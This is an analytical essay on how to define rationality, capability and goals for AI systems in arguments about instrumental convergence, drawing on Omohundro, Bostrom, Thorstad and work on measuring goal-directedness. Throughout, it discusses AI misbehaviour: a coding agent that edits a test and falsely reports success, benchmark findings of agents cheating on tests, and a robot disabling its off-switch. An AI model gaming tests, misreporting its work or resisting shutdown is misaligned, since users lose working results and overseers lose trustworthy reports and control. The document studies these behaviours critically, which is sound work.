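# Defining "rational" and "capable" for AI systems without relying on human goals

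## The convergence claim and the definitions it needs

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different ends, including artificial agents, will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gathering resources. Its current form goes back to two papers, one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Much of the worry that advanced AI could take power away from people is based on it. The hypothesis applies only to agents that are rational enough and capable enough.

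Anyone arguing for or against instrumental convergence has to define "rational" and "capable" without relying on what people want. In ordinary engineering usage, an AI system is capable if it does what its users ask, and it behaves rationally if its output suits their purpose. Under those definitions, the hypothesis would be about machines that serve people well, but it is meant to be about systems whose goals may have nothing to do with ours.

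### Goals, policies and utility

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else it pursues. For someone who takes a bus to a concert, the bus ride is an instrumental goal and the music may be a final one. A human-set goal is the objective a designer, user or grader holds a system to. A thermostat's owner wants a warm room, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat has any goal at all.

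A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it can meet. It describes behaviour from the outside and leaves open why the system behaves so; two programs with quite different code can have the same policy. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, to represent how strongly an agent prefers it. When an agent is unsure what an action *a* will lead to, the expected utility of the action is the average over possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

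EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action for which this number is highest.

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of good chess games it plays, and there is a 50% chance that an engineer will switch it off for good tonight. If it leaves the switch alone, it is equally likely to play 100 more games or none, so its expected utility is 50. If it uses the time of ten games to disable the switch, it plays 90 games for certain. A maximiser therefore disables the switch. The arithmetic is the same for a robot that counts grains of sand, which makes this a simple example of instrumental convergence. But the result depends on the numbers and on the goal. If disabling the switch takes the time of sixty games, the maximiser leaves it alone, because 40 games is fewer than the expected 50. A robot that gets its highest utility from being off leaves the switch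 alone however little time disabling it takes.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and whether the system runs on neural nets or theorem provers. He argued that such a system will improve itself, because better algorithms improve its performance at the goal from then on. It will protect its utility function, because a later version with a different utility function would act against the current one. It will resist shutdown, and it will acquire space, time, free energy and matter,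 because having more of them helps with almost every goal. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a system whose utility depends on the contents of its own stored utility function and which therefore does best by rewriting it.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to the chess robot: a robot that is off plays no chess, so if good chess is its goal, it should try to stay on. This shows that staying on would serve the robot's goal. The prediction that the robot will act to stay on follows only if it does what it should do, given its goal. A definition of rationality therefore has to connect what would serve a system's goal to what the system will do.

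Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He granted some weak exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making, which would exclude a goal that appears only in its manual.

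Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He attached many qualifications. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that arrives after its rivals have secured all the resources may have nowhere to expand. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

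Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He distinguished this from a more demanding notion of rationality under which some goals would themselves be irrational, though philosophers dispute whether the case for the two theses uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. His usage suits a definition that doesn't rely on human goals, because the sand-counter is intelligent if it plans well, however pointless the counting looks to us. But it gives no procedure for finding out which final goal a given system has, and it doesn't separate skill at reasoning from the power to get things done. Bostrom acknowledged part of the problem when he allowed that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

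### Three claims inside one thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the premise and conclusion of an inference in Bostrom's formulation. The premise, *Goal Realization*, is that several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. The conclusion, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values. Thorstad then adds *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that agents would be likely to pursue those values to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments about existential risk depend on this third claim.

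Thorstad uses his own case to show why Goal Realization does not imply the rest of the convergence claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the others to one. Most people pursue some money, far fewer pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone pursues control of the world. Thorstad also points out that several recent writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. That version is easier to defend but predicts less, because it describes what would help an agent achieve a goal, not what the agent will do.

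Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, including formal theorems, fail to establish the catastrophic claim. He first sets aside another difficulty, which is that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit depend on the assumption that we can model artificial agents well as having goals and optimising for them, often as expected-utility maximisers. The definitions have to support that assumption, and each claim requires something different of them. Goal Realization already involves capability, because extra computing power improves a system's chances only if the system can use it. Goal Pursuit adds rationality, because the agent must respond to the fact that a means would help. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires vast capability and final goals in which nothing outweighs the gain.

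### How human goals get into a definition

The most common route is the standard of success. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the definition that most students of the field learn first. For each possible sequence of inputs, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given those inputs and its built-in knowledge. The measure scores sequences of environment states, and a designer typically devises it. Russell and Norvig base the score on the environment because an agent that graded itself could achieve perfect rationality through self-delusion.

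Suppose the designer of their vacuum cleaner scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can then clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. So the designer changes the measure to one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. In a world of two squares, an agent that sucks up dirt when it finds some and otherwise moves to the other square is now rational. If the designer adds a penalty of one point for every move, the same agent does badly because it keeps moving between clean squares, though nothing inside it has changed. On this definition, rationality is a relation between an agent and a performance measure that a person chooses.

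One could replace the designer's measure with the agent's own utility function and keep the rest of the definition. The textbook links the two. According to a set of online notes on *Intelligent Agents*, the utility function is essentially an internalisation of the performance measure, and an agent that maximises it is rational by the external measure if the two agree. The convergence thesis is mostly about cases where they disagree. Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, another reader's summary, gives a blunter version, in which machines have no desires or preferences of their own and the measure comes from the designer. If that were strictly true, machines would have no goals of their own for the orthogonality thesis to describe. The replacement therefore needs an account of what makes a goal the machine's.

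Human goals can also enter a definition through the observer. Russell and Norvig note that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Bostrom gives the example of a vending machine described as "taking a long time to think" about someone's hot chocolate. In both cases, the goal that comes to mind, correct sums or hot chocolate, is what people bought the machine to provide.

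This problem affects the central argument as well as the harmless examples. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space in which people defined them. It therefore makes no sense, on this view, to suppose as Omohundro does that such a program, given more computing power, would step outside the game to defend its power supply. Both sides say the machine has the goal of playing chess, but the post means finding the best move in a tree of legal positions, while Omohundro means winning games in the physical world. Omohundro's talk includes a third candidate, increasing the number in an internal register that counts wins, which a program could do without playing at all. All three goals may recommend the same moves at the board.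 They differ on whether to protect the power supply or tamper with the register, and the convergence thesis makes its predictions about such actions. The Utrecht objection is right about a program whose only available actions are chess moves. The post anticipates the reply that other algorithms may search a wider space, and it is still unclear which of these goals those algorithms have.

Training is the third route, and perhaps the hardest to close off for current systems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that the models behind coding agents learn mostly from verifiable rewards. An environment supplies a snapshot of a code repository, a description of a problem and a hidden test suite, and the model earns the reward by passing the tests. This training strengthens whatever behaviour passes tests that people wrote. A trained agent's skill at passing them is therefore good evidence of what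 the training selected for, but much weaker evidence of what the agent pursues, if it pursues anything. When evaluators then measure its capability with similar tests, the human goal has entered twice, in training and in evaluation. Selection is also imprecise. Thorstad cites an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. It was incompetent at the goal people had set but rather good at collecting keys.

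### The agent that edits its tests

This report will return to the following example. A user gives a coding agent a program that fails one of its tests and tells the agent to make the program pass. The function returns 5, but the test expects 7. The agent has permission to edit every file in the project. It changes the 7 to a 5 in the test file, runs the suite and reports that all tests pass.

The agent did not repair the function, but that alone does not show that it could not. If it repairs the function as soon as someone locks the test file, it had the ability all along. Whether it was irrational depends on its goal. Its one-character edit was about as efficient a way as exists to get a passing report, but could not produce a working program. An observer who may choose the goal after watching the behaviour can make any behaviour look like success, so it is a little too easy to say that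 the agent was good at something other than what the user had in mind.

Real coding agents sometimes game their tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment in which agents could easily hardcode the answers to test cases or edit the test files. They checked for cheating with hidden unit tests, a language model judge and a check for edits to the test files, and observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible tests, which exercise features one at a time, with their scores on held-out tests that combine the features. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, and the gap between the two scores widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this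 gap as a measure of gaming, but the gap alone cannot distinguish gaming from inability. An agent that built each feature in good faith but could not make them work together would also show a gap, and smaller models had larger gaps, which inability would also produce.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation organisation METR shows how much a model's measured capability can depend on whose goal sets the standard. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, a more than twentyfold difference. The larger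 figure isn't a clean measure of what the model can do for its own goals either. It partly reflects how easy those particular tasks were to cheat on, and exploiting a loophole in a scoring script doesn't help with 270 hours of real software work.

### Four tests for a definition

These cases suggest four tests for any definition of "rational" or "capable" that is to support the convergence thesis.

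1. It rules some behaviour out. Every policy maximises some utility function, if only the one that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. If rationality asks for no more than that, the coding agent is rational, and so is a program that types at random.

2. It does not presuppose human-set goals. One way to check is to change what people wanted while holding the system and its surroundings fixed. If the verdict changes, as it did for the vacuum cleaner when the designer added a penalty for moving, a human goal is part of the definition. People's goals may still have caused the system to be as it is, through training; they may not be part of what the word means.

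3. People can apply it to real systems. In principle, as *Intelligent Agents* has it, an experimenter could write out an agent's whole policy by trying every possible sequence of inputs, but the table would be infinite unless one capped the length of the sequences. A usable definition has to work from evidence that someone can collect, such as a finite number of runs, the system's internals or the record of its training.

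4. It keeps one sense throughout the argument it serves. It is easy to show that coding agents are "capable" by citing benchmark scores, and then to conclude that "capable" agents will gather resources, when the word has come to mean the power to bring about one's own ends. The coding agent that turned a 7 into a 5 scores full marks on the first meaning if nobody inspects the test file, and its edit tells us very little about the second.

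## Attributing goals from behaviour

A definition that leaves out human-set goals could start from the goal an observer infers from a machine's behaviour. But the observer has to restrict which goals count. Otherwise the inference is uninformative, because every behaviour is the best possible way of pursuing some goal.

### A goal for every behaviour

Take any system and its policy. Call a complete record of what the system senses and does a history, and let *H* be the set of all histories that can occur while the system follows its policy. Now define a utility function over histories:

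U(*h*) = 1 if *h* is in *H*, and 0 otherwise

The system gets a utility of 1 whatever its surroundings do, and no policy can get more, so it is an expected-utility maximiser. The same argument applies to a rock, which is optimal for the goal that assigns 1 to the histories in which it lies still until something pushes it. It also applies to the coding agent that edited its test file, and would still apply if the agent had instead repaired the function or deleted the project.

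The function has to assign its number to the whole history. If it instead assigned 1 to each act that fits the policy, a system might get a higher total by first preventing its own destruction, to have time for more such acts, and its actual behaviour would no longer be optimal.

An even emptier goal is the reward function that gives zero to everything. It is consistent with whatever a system does, because no action is then worse than any other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recalls this as a classical result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour. A goal made to fit one system's behaviour also doesn't always rule out other behaviour. For a program that types at random, *H* contains every possible text, so any other typing program maximises the same function. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor,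 timorl and Virgo, 2024) reports a general version of this for a framework in which an observer attributes a goal and beliefs together. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and an interpretation can specify a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic.

If any behaviour can count as pursuing a goal, the convergence thesis is hard to defend. Electricity and computer chips are of no use to a rock whose utility depends on lying still, or to a robot that only twitches and gets its full utility from twitching exactly as it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues more generally that, because not all behaviour puts humanity at risk, a concept of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour cannot imply that AI does.

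### The intentional stance

On the standard view, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer is justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict what the system will do. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, where the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, and the design stance, where the observer predicts from how someone designed the system to work.

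Goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour fail this test. An observer must already know every twitch to write down the twitching robot's utility function, so the function predicts no more than a list of twitches would. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function. It argues that the useful thing to know about a system is whether modelling it as a maximiser is a good idea. If it is, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller.

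*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is better described by its goal. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, so in one sense it merely reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

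The design stance is the one that relies on human-set goals, and it is easy to confuse with the intentional stance when a machine works as intended. With a pocket calculator, both lead an observer to expect correct sums. The predictions differ for the coding agent. An observer who reasons from what its makers wanted expects it to repair the function, while one who ascribes to it the goal of a passing report can also expect the edit to the test file. An observer taking the intentional stance ascribes whichever goal predicts behaviour better, and uses the makers' wishes only as a hint about which goals to consider.

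Dennett's test is informal. To apply it, an observer must first specify which behaviour a given goal predicts, given that real agents make mistakes, and which alternative description an explanation based on the goal must improve on.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when facing a wall", while an agent is described by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way, and the calculation gives a particular observer's probability that the agent description is the right one.

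It has four steps. The observer lists possible devices, gives each a prior weight, and averages the probabilities they assign to the outputs actually seen, given the inputs. Call the result M_d. The observer does the same for possible agents, by listing goals, working out the best actions for each, and allowing for some rate of mistakes. Call that result M_g. Next, the observer gives the two groups equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then yields

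P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A goal that an observer constructs to fit the observed behaviour gets no special advantage here, because its prior weight is small. In the most general version, a description ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose a system makes 25 moves, each in one of four directions. A goal that lists those moves needs about 50 bits, so its weight is about 2^−50, which is also the probability of guessing all 25 moves correctly. The small weight cancels the advantage of the perfect fit, so the goal does no better than chance.

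To test the method, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle by hand through a grid of squares with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device's move depended only on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 situations and about 10^14 possible deterministic rules for choosing a move. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. It took a best move with some probability and any other move with the rest, and the calculation averaged over all such error rates. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

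| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changes its target from one balloon to another halfway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
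| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. This definition therefore separates having a goal from being good at reaching it, an advantage over the textbook definition of rationality. The random path is hard to describe either way. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both.

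Other rows show how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. The path that changes target gets its agent score of 30.3 only because the calculation allows agents to switch goals. When each agent must keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the device description scores much better. The wall-following path counts as a device, and Orseau and colleagues give the good reason that a simple reactive rule already explains it. But "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the calculation did not test that explanation.

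In the general version, the list of devices also includes any planning program combined with a goal, because that combination is itself an input-output mapping. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the planning program, and evidence for agency can't grow beyond that. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But the comparison doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent, and they propose to compensate by doubling the length penalty on goals. For systems near the boundary between agent and device, such as the thermostat, the verdict will depend on penalties like these, which can't be determined from the thermostat itself.

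### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as its baseline, in place of the device in *Agents and Devices*. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. MEG gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas *Agents and Devices* gives the probability that a system is an agent.

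To predict behaviour from a utility function U, they need to allow for agents of every level of competence. So they consider each level of expected utility *u* that some policy can attain. Many policies may attain the same level. From these they take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most random one, because it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does by U. Call this policy πᵤ. The goal-directedness of an actual policy π with respect to U is then

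MEG(π, U) = maxᵤ E[ Σₜ ( log πᵤ(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here aₜ is the action that π takes at decision *t*, sₜ is the information available to it, and *n* is the number of actions it can choose from. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E averages over the situations and actions that π produces. The first logarithm increases as πᵤ predicts the action better. The second is the value for random guessing, so the difference is zero when the goal doesn't help predict the action. For a single decision, πᵤ picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(a)), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably.

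Suppose a system has two actions, and a goal gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The system picks the first 90% of the time. The best predictor gives that action a probability of 90%, which requires β = ln 9, or about 2.2. In base-2 logarithms, the predictor's average log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47, compared with −1 for random guessing. The system's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A system that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always takes the first action scores 1 bit, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would make the three scores 0.37, 0 and 0.69. Their example is a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

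A system that always takes the *second* action also scores 1 bit, since the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly when β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they think doing that badly is as unlikely to be an accident as doing well. They add that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

The score provably has three further properties. Rescaling a utility function, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. The score ranges from 0, for random choice, to the sum of log *n* over all decisions, for uniquely optimal choice. And a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so a rock that can do only one thing scores 0 for every goal, as one would hope. Because the upper limit grows with the number of decisions, ten independent choices like the one above score 5.3 bits, and a higher total can reflect more evidence rather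 than a more single-minded system.

When nobody knows the utility function, the observer searches a class of them and keeps the highest score. The triviality problem returns if the class includes every utility function over the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about variables other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They give a language model as an example where the choice of variables matters, since we would learn very little from measuring its goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

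Their tests used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 in the top right, and wind sometimes blows it upwards. They first replaced a growing share of a good policy's choices with random ones. With 10% of choices random, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward function and 26.1 for the best function found by a search with a small neural network. With 50% random, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90% random, both were close to 0.

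The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising for a policy that takes the best action nine times out of ten. The error model probably explains part of it. An agent with a fixed β makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, and a policy that is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly longer route doesn't fit that pattern well. *Agents and Devices* instead assumes that all mistakes are equally likely.

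In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging the rewarded region from one square to four, and tested the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9, while the score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. They explain that the policy always heads for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. With a single rewarded square, the search returned 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, which fits their warning that the search gives only a lower bound. The experiments are small and use a toy grid, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable for larger systems.

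Suppose the coding agent makes one decision, in which it can repair the function, edit the test, or leave everything alone, and it always edits the test. If the goal is that the suite reports a pass, repairing and editing both achieve it. The best prediction therefore gives each a probability of one half, and the agent scores log 3 − log 2, or 0.58 bits out of a possible 1.58. If the goal is that the function returns 7, editing the test and leaving everything alone are equally bad, and no option is worse. The agent's score therefore has the same size but takes the negative sign, giving −0.58. So far, these scores are only modest evidence about what the agent pursues.

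Now suppose the test file is locked half the time, so that edits fail, and the agent repairs the function whenever the file is locked. Its score for the passing report rises to 1.08 bits, while its score for the working function is only 0.08. Under either goal, the agent should repair the function when the file is locked, but only the goal of a passing report also allows it to edit an unlocked file, so only that goal fits its behaviour in both situations. If the agent had kept trying to edit the locked file, the reactive rule "when a test fails, overwrite the expected value" would have predicted its behaviour better than either goal.

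MEG does not show whether a passing test report is a final or an instrumental goal of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later. For example, an agent that can affect the user's approval only through the test report scores at least as high for the report as for approval. They consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for long-term outcomes. But it is a limitation for the convergence thesis, which depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals.

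### What the observer has to choose

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with pathological cases. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about, and an indifferent mouse may wander in the same way. If the grid instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants the black hole behaves no differently from one that moves at random. Similarly, if the coding agent could only repair the function or edit the test, both options would produce a passing report, and its score for that goal would be 0. These cases are a limited problem for the measure. Rajcic and Søgaard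 call them technical problems that one could easily address, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence. When every option leads to the same result, the agent's choice provides no evidence about that goal, so 0 is the right score.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be turned into another goal by adding a condition. An observer can tell two such goals apart by finding a situation in which one allows an action that the other rules out, as the open test file did for the coding agent. But more conditions can always be added, so any number of tests will leave a family of goals that predict the behaviour equally well. In CliffWorld, the best-fitting member of the family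 was narrower than the reward for which the policy was optimal.

Allowing for different beliefs makes the family larger still. McGregor and colleagues note that their framework does not separate the goal an observer attributes to a system from the environment the observer thinks the system believes it is in. An agent that edits the test may want a passing report, or it may want a working program and believe that whoever wrote the test meant to type 5. The edit is optimal under both interpretations. They regard such multiple attributions as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is a choice and so is how one applies it. That is consistent with Dennett, but anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do next still has to choose between the interpretations.

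Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats the system as a lone agent in an environment that does not react strategically. If two mice in the grid are watching each other, a good move for one depends on what the other will do. Game theory can handle this in principle, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard instead suggest observing how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. This would produce more evidence, but someone would still have to interpret it.

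Abel and colleagues make a more general argument about a common account of agency, on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer brings, and they call these commitments together a reference frame.

The system must have a boundary. An observer can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as separate, and can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. The system must be the source of its own actions, and what counts as a source depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. It must also have a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Finally, the system must adapt to what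 it senses. A fixed rule that produces different actions for different inputs counts as adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

The boundary matters for the coding agent too. If the observer draws it around the language model, the test file is part of the environment, which the agent changed to get its report. If the boundary includes the whole project, the edit happened inside the system and only the report crossed the boundary. The choice of variables matters just as much, because it can change the score of the same agent. When the test file is always open, the agent scores 0.58 bits for the goal of a passing report. If the observer also records how many characters the agent changes, and considers the goal of a passing report with as few changes as possible, editing the test becomes the only best option and the score rises to the maximum of 1.58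 bits.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they repeatedly describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their examples show that the result depends on choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary.

### Whether the choices bring human goals back in

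Observers tend to choose candidate goals from what people care about, such as cheese, balloons or a designer's reward function. In CliffWorld, one policy scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward but more than ten times as high for another goal, which an observer who tested only the reward would have missed. Some of the higher score may arise because a neural network can fit the behaviour closely. Even so, a low score for a human-set goal is weak evidence that a system has no goal at all.

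Human purposes can also enter through the measure of simplicity. "It wants to win at Go" is a short description of AlphaGo's policy network partly because people already know the game. A goal of similar structure that no person has ever had would take much longer to explain, and an observer who prefers simple goals would be slower to find it. Orseau and colleagues state that their probability incorporates the observer's biases and background knowledge. This bias may decide the result when the record of behaviour is short, but in their general version it matters less as the record grows, because the prior weights stay fixed while the evidence accumulates.

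But neither route makes human goals part of what the definition means. Suppose the user had wanted the test to expect 5 all along, and everything else stayed the same. An ordinary evaluation would then count the coding agent's edit as a success instead of a failure. The agent's score for the passing report would still be 1.08 bits, and its score for a function that returns 7 would still be 0.08 bits. As long as the observer keeps the same variables and candidates, the scores depend on what the agent does and what its actions cause.

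Dependence on a frame need not be arbitrary either. A train's speed depends on whether an observer measures it from the platform or from another train, but once the observer has chosen, the answer is not up to them. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency. Observers can still compare frames by how well they predict, and Abel and colleagues suggest that one might formalise Dennett's stance as a principle for selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power. The coding agent gives a small example of such a comparison. Its two scores, 1.08 and 0.08, concern the same decisions and the same baseline, so they are comparable, and a frame that includes the test report scores better than one that records only what the function returns.

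An observer who selects frames in this way should judge predictions on situations that played no part in choosing the goal, since otherwise a goal tailored to the observed behaviour will again be selected. These situations should include the kind that the definition is meant to cover. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score holds only for the situations a policy encounters, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference at the start leads them to different places. They think that deliberately changing a system's surroundings, as causal tests of agency do, may help to separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour.

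The situations relevant to the convergence thesis are those in which a system could get more resources or prevent someone from switching it off. People choose these situations because they worry about them, so their concerns determine which variables are studied, but not the result, since a system may turn out to be indifferent to its own power supply. But such situations are rare in ordinary use and can be dangerous to set up. If a chess program would make the same moves whether its goal was to find the best legal move or to win games in the physical world, no score computed from chess games will distinguish the two goals.

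## Attributing goals from a system's inner workings and history

When two goals would lead to the same chess moves, an observer can still examine how the program chooses them. A program that searches only a tree of legal positions cannot take its power supply into account, but one that also models the room around it might. On several accounts of agency, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works or how it came to work that way.

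### Beliefs and desires

Much of the philosophy of action follows Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that people act intentionally when a desire and a belief give them a reason to act and also cause the action. For example, someone might run because she wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at nine. On this view, her goal is what she desires, whether or not an observer finds it useful to mention. Michael Bratman later argued that intentions are a kind of state separate from desires and beliefs. The runner may want both to catch the train and to get a coffee, but once she intends to catch the train, she will stick to that by default and form further intentions, such as to buy a ticket. Many instrumental goals arise this way.

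The belief and desire also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, knows that loosening his grip would do it, and is so unnerved by the thought that his hand slips. His belief and desire cause him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally. Philosophers have not agreed on what the right way is, so the belief-desire account can list what an agent needs but does not settle every case.

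On this account, the coding agent's goal depends on which pair of states produced its edit. The agent may have wanted a working program and thought the test was wrong, and its behaviour alone could not rule this out. Its internals could, by showing that the agent represented 7 as the correct answer and made the edit anyway.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts a test from research on animals to judge whether a program has beliefs. By this test, a system with beliefs has informational states that are separate enough from its motivational states to combine with different motives. The informational states also have some structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and the system adjusts them in light of new evidence. The separation matters for convergence because an agent that knows how to get more computing power can use the same knowledge for chess or counting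 sand.

Dung adds that acting for reasons may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or revise them. He proposes that beliefs and reflection are together enough for intentional agency, even without consciousness, and leaves open whether less would be enough. He also reports Patrick Butlin's less demanding view that a system acts for reasons if it represents the likely results of its actions, and their value, and chooses accordingly. Butlin's version is enough for the convergence argument, which applies to a robot that calculates that it will play more chess if it stays on, even if it never reflects on the calculation.

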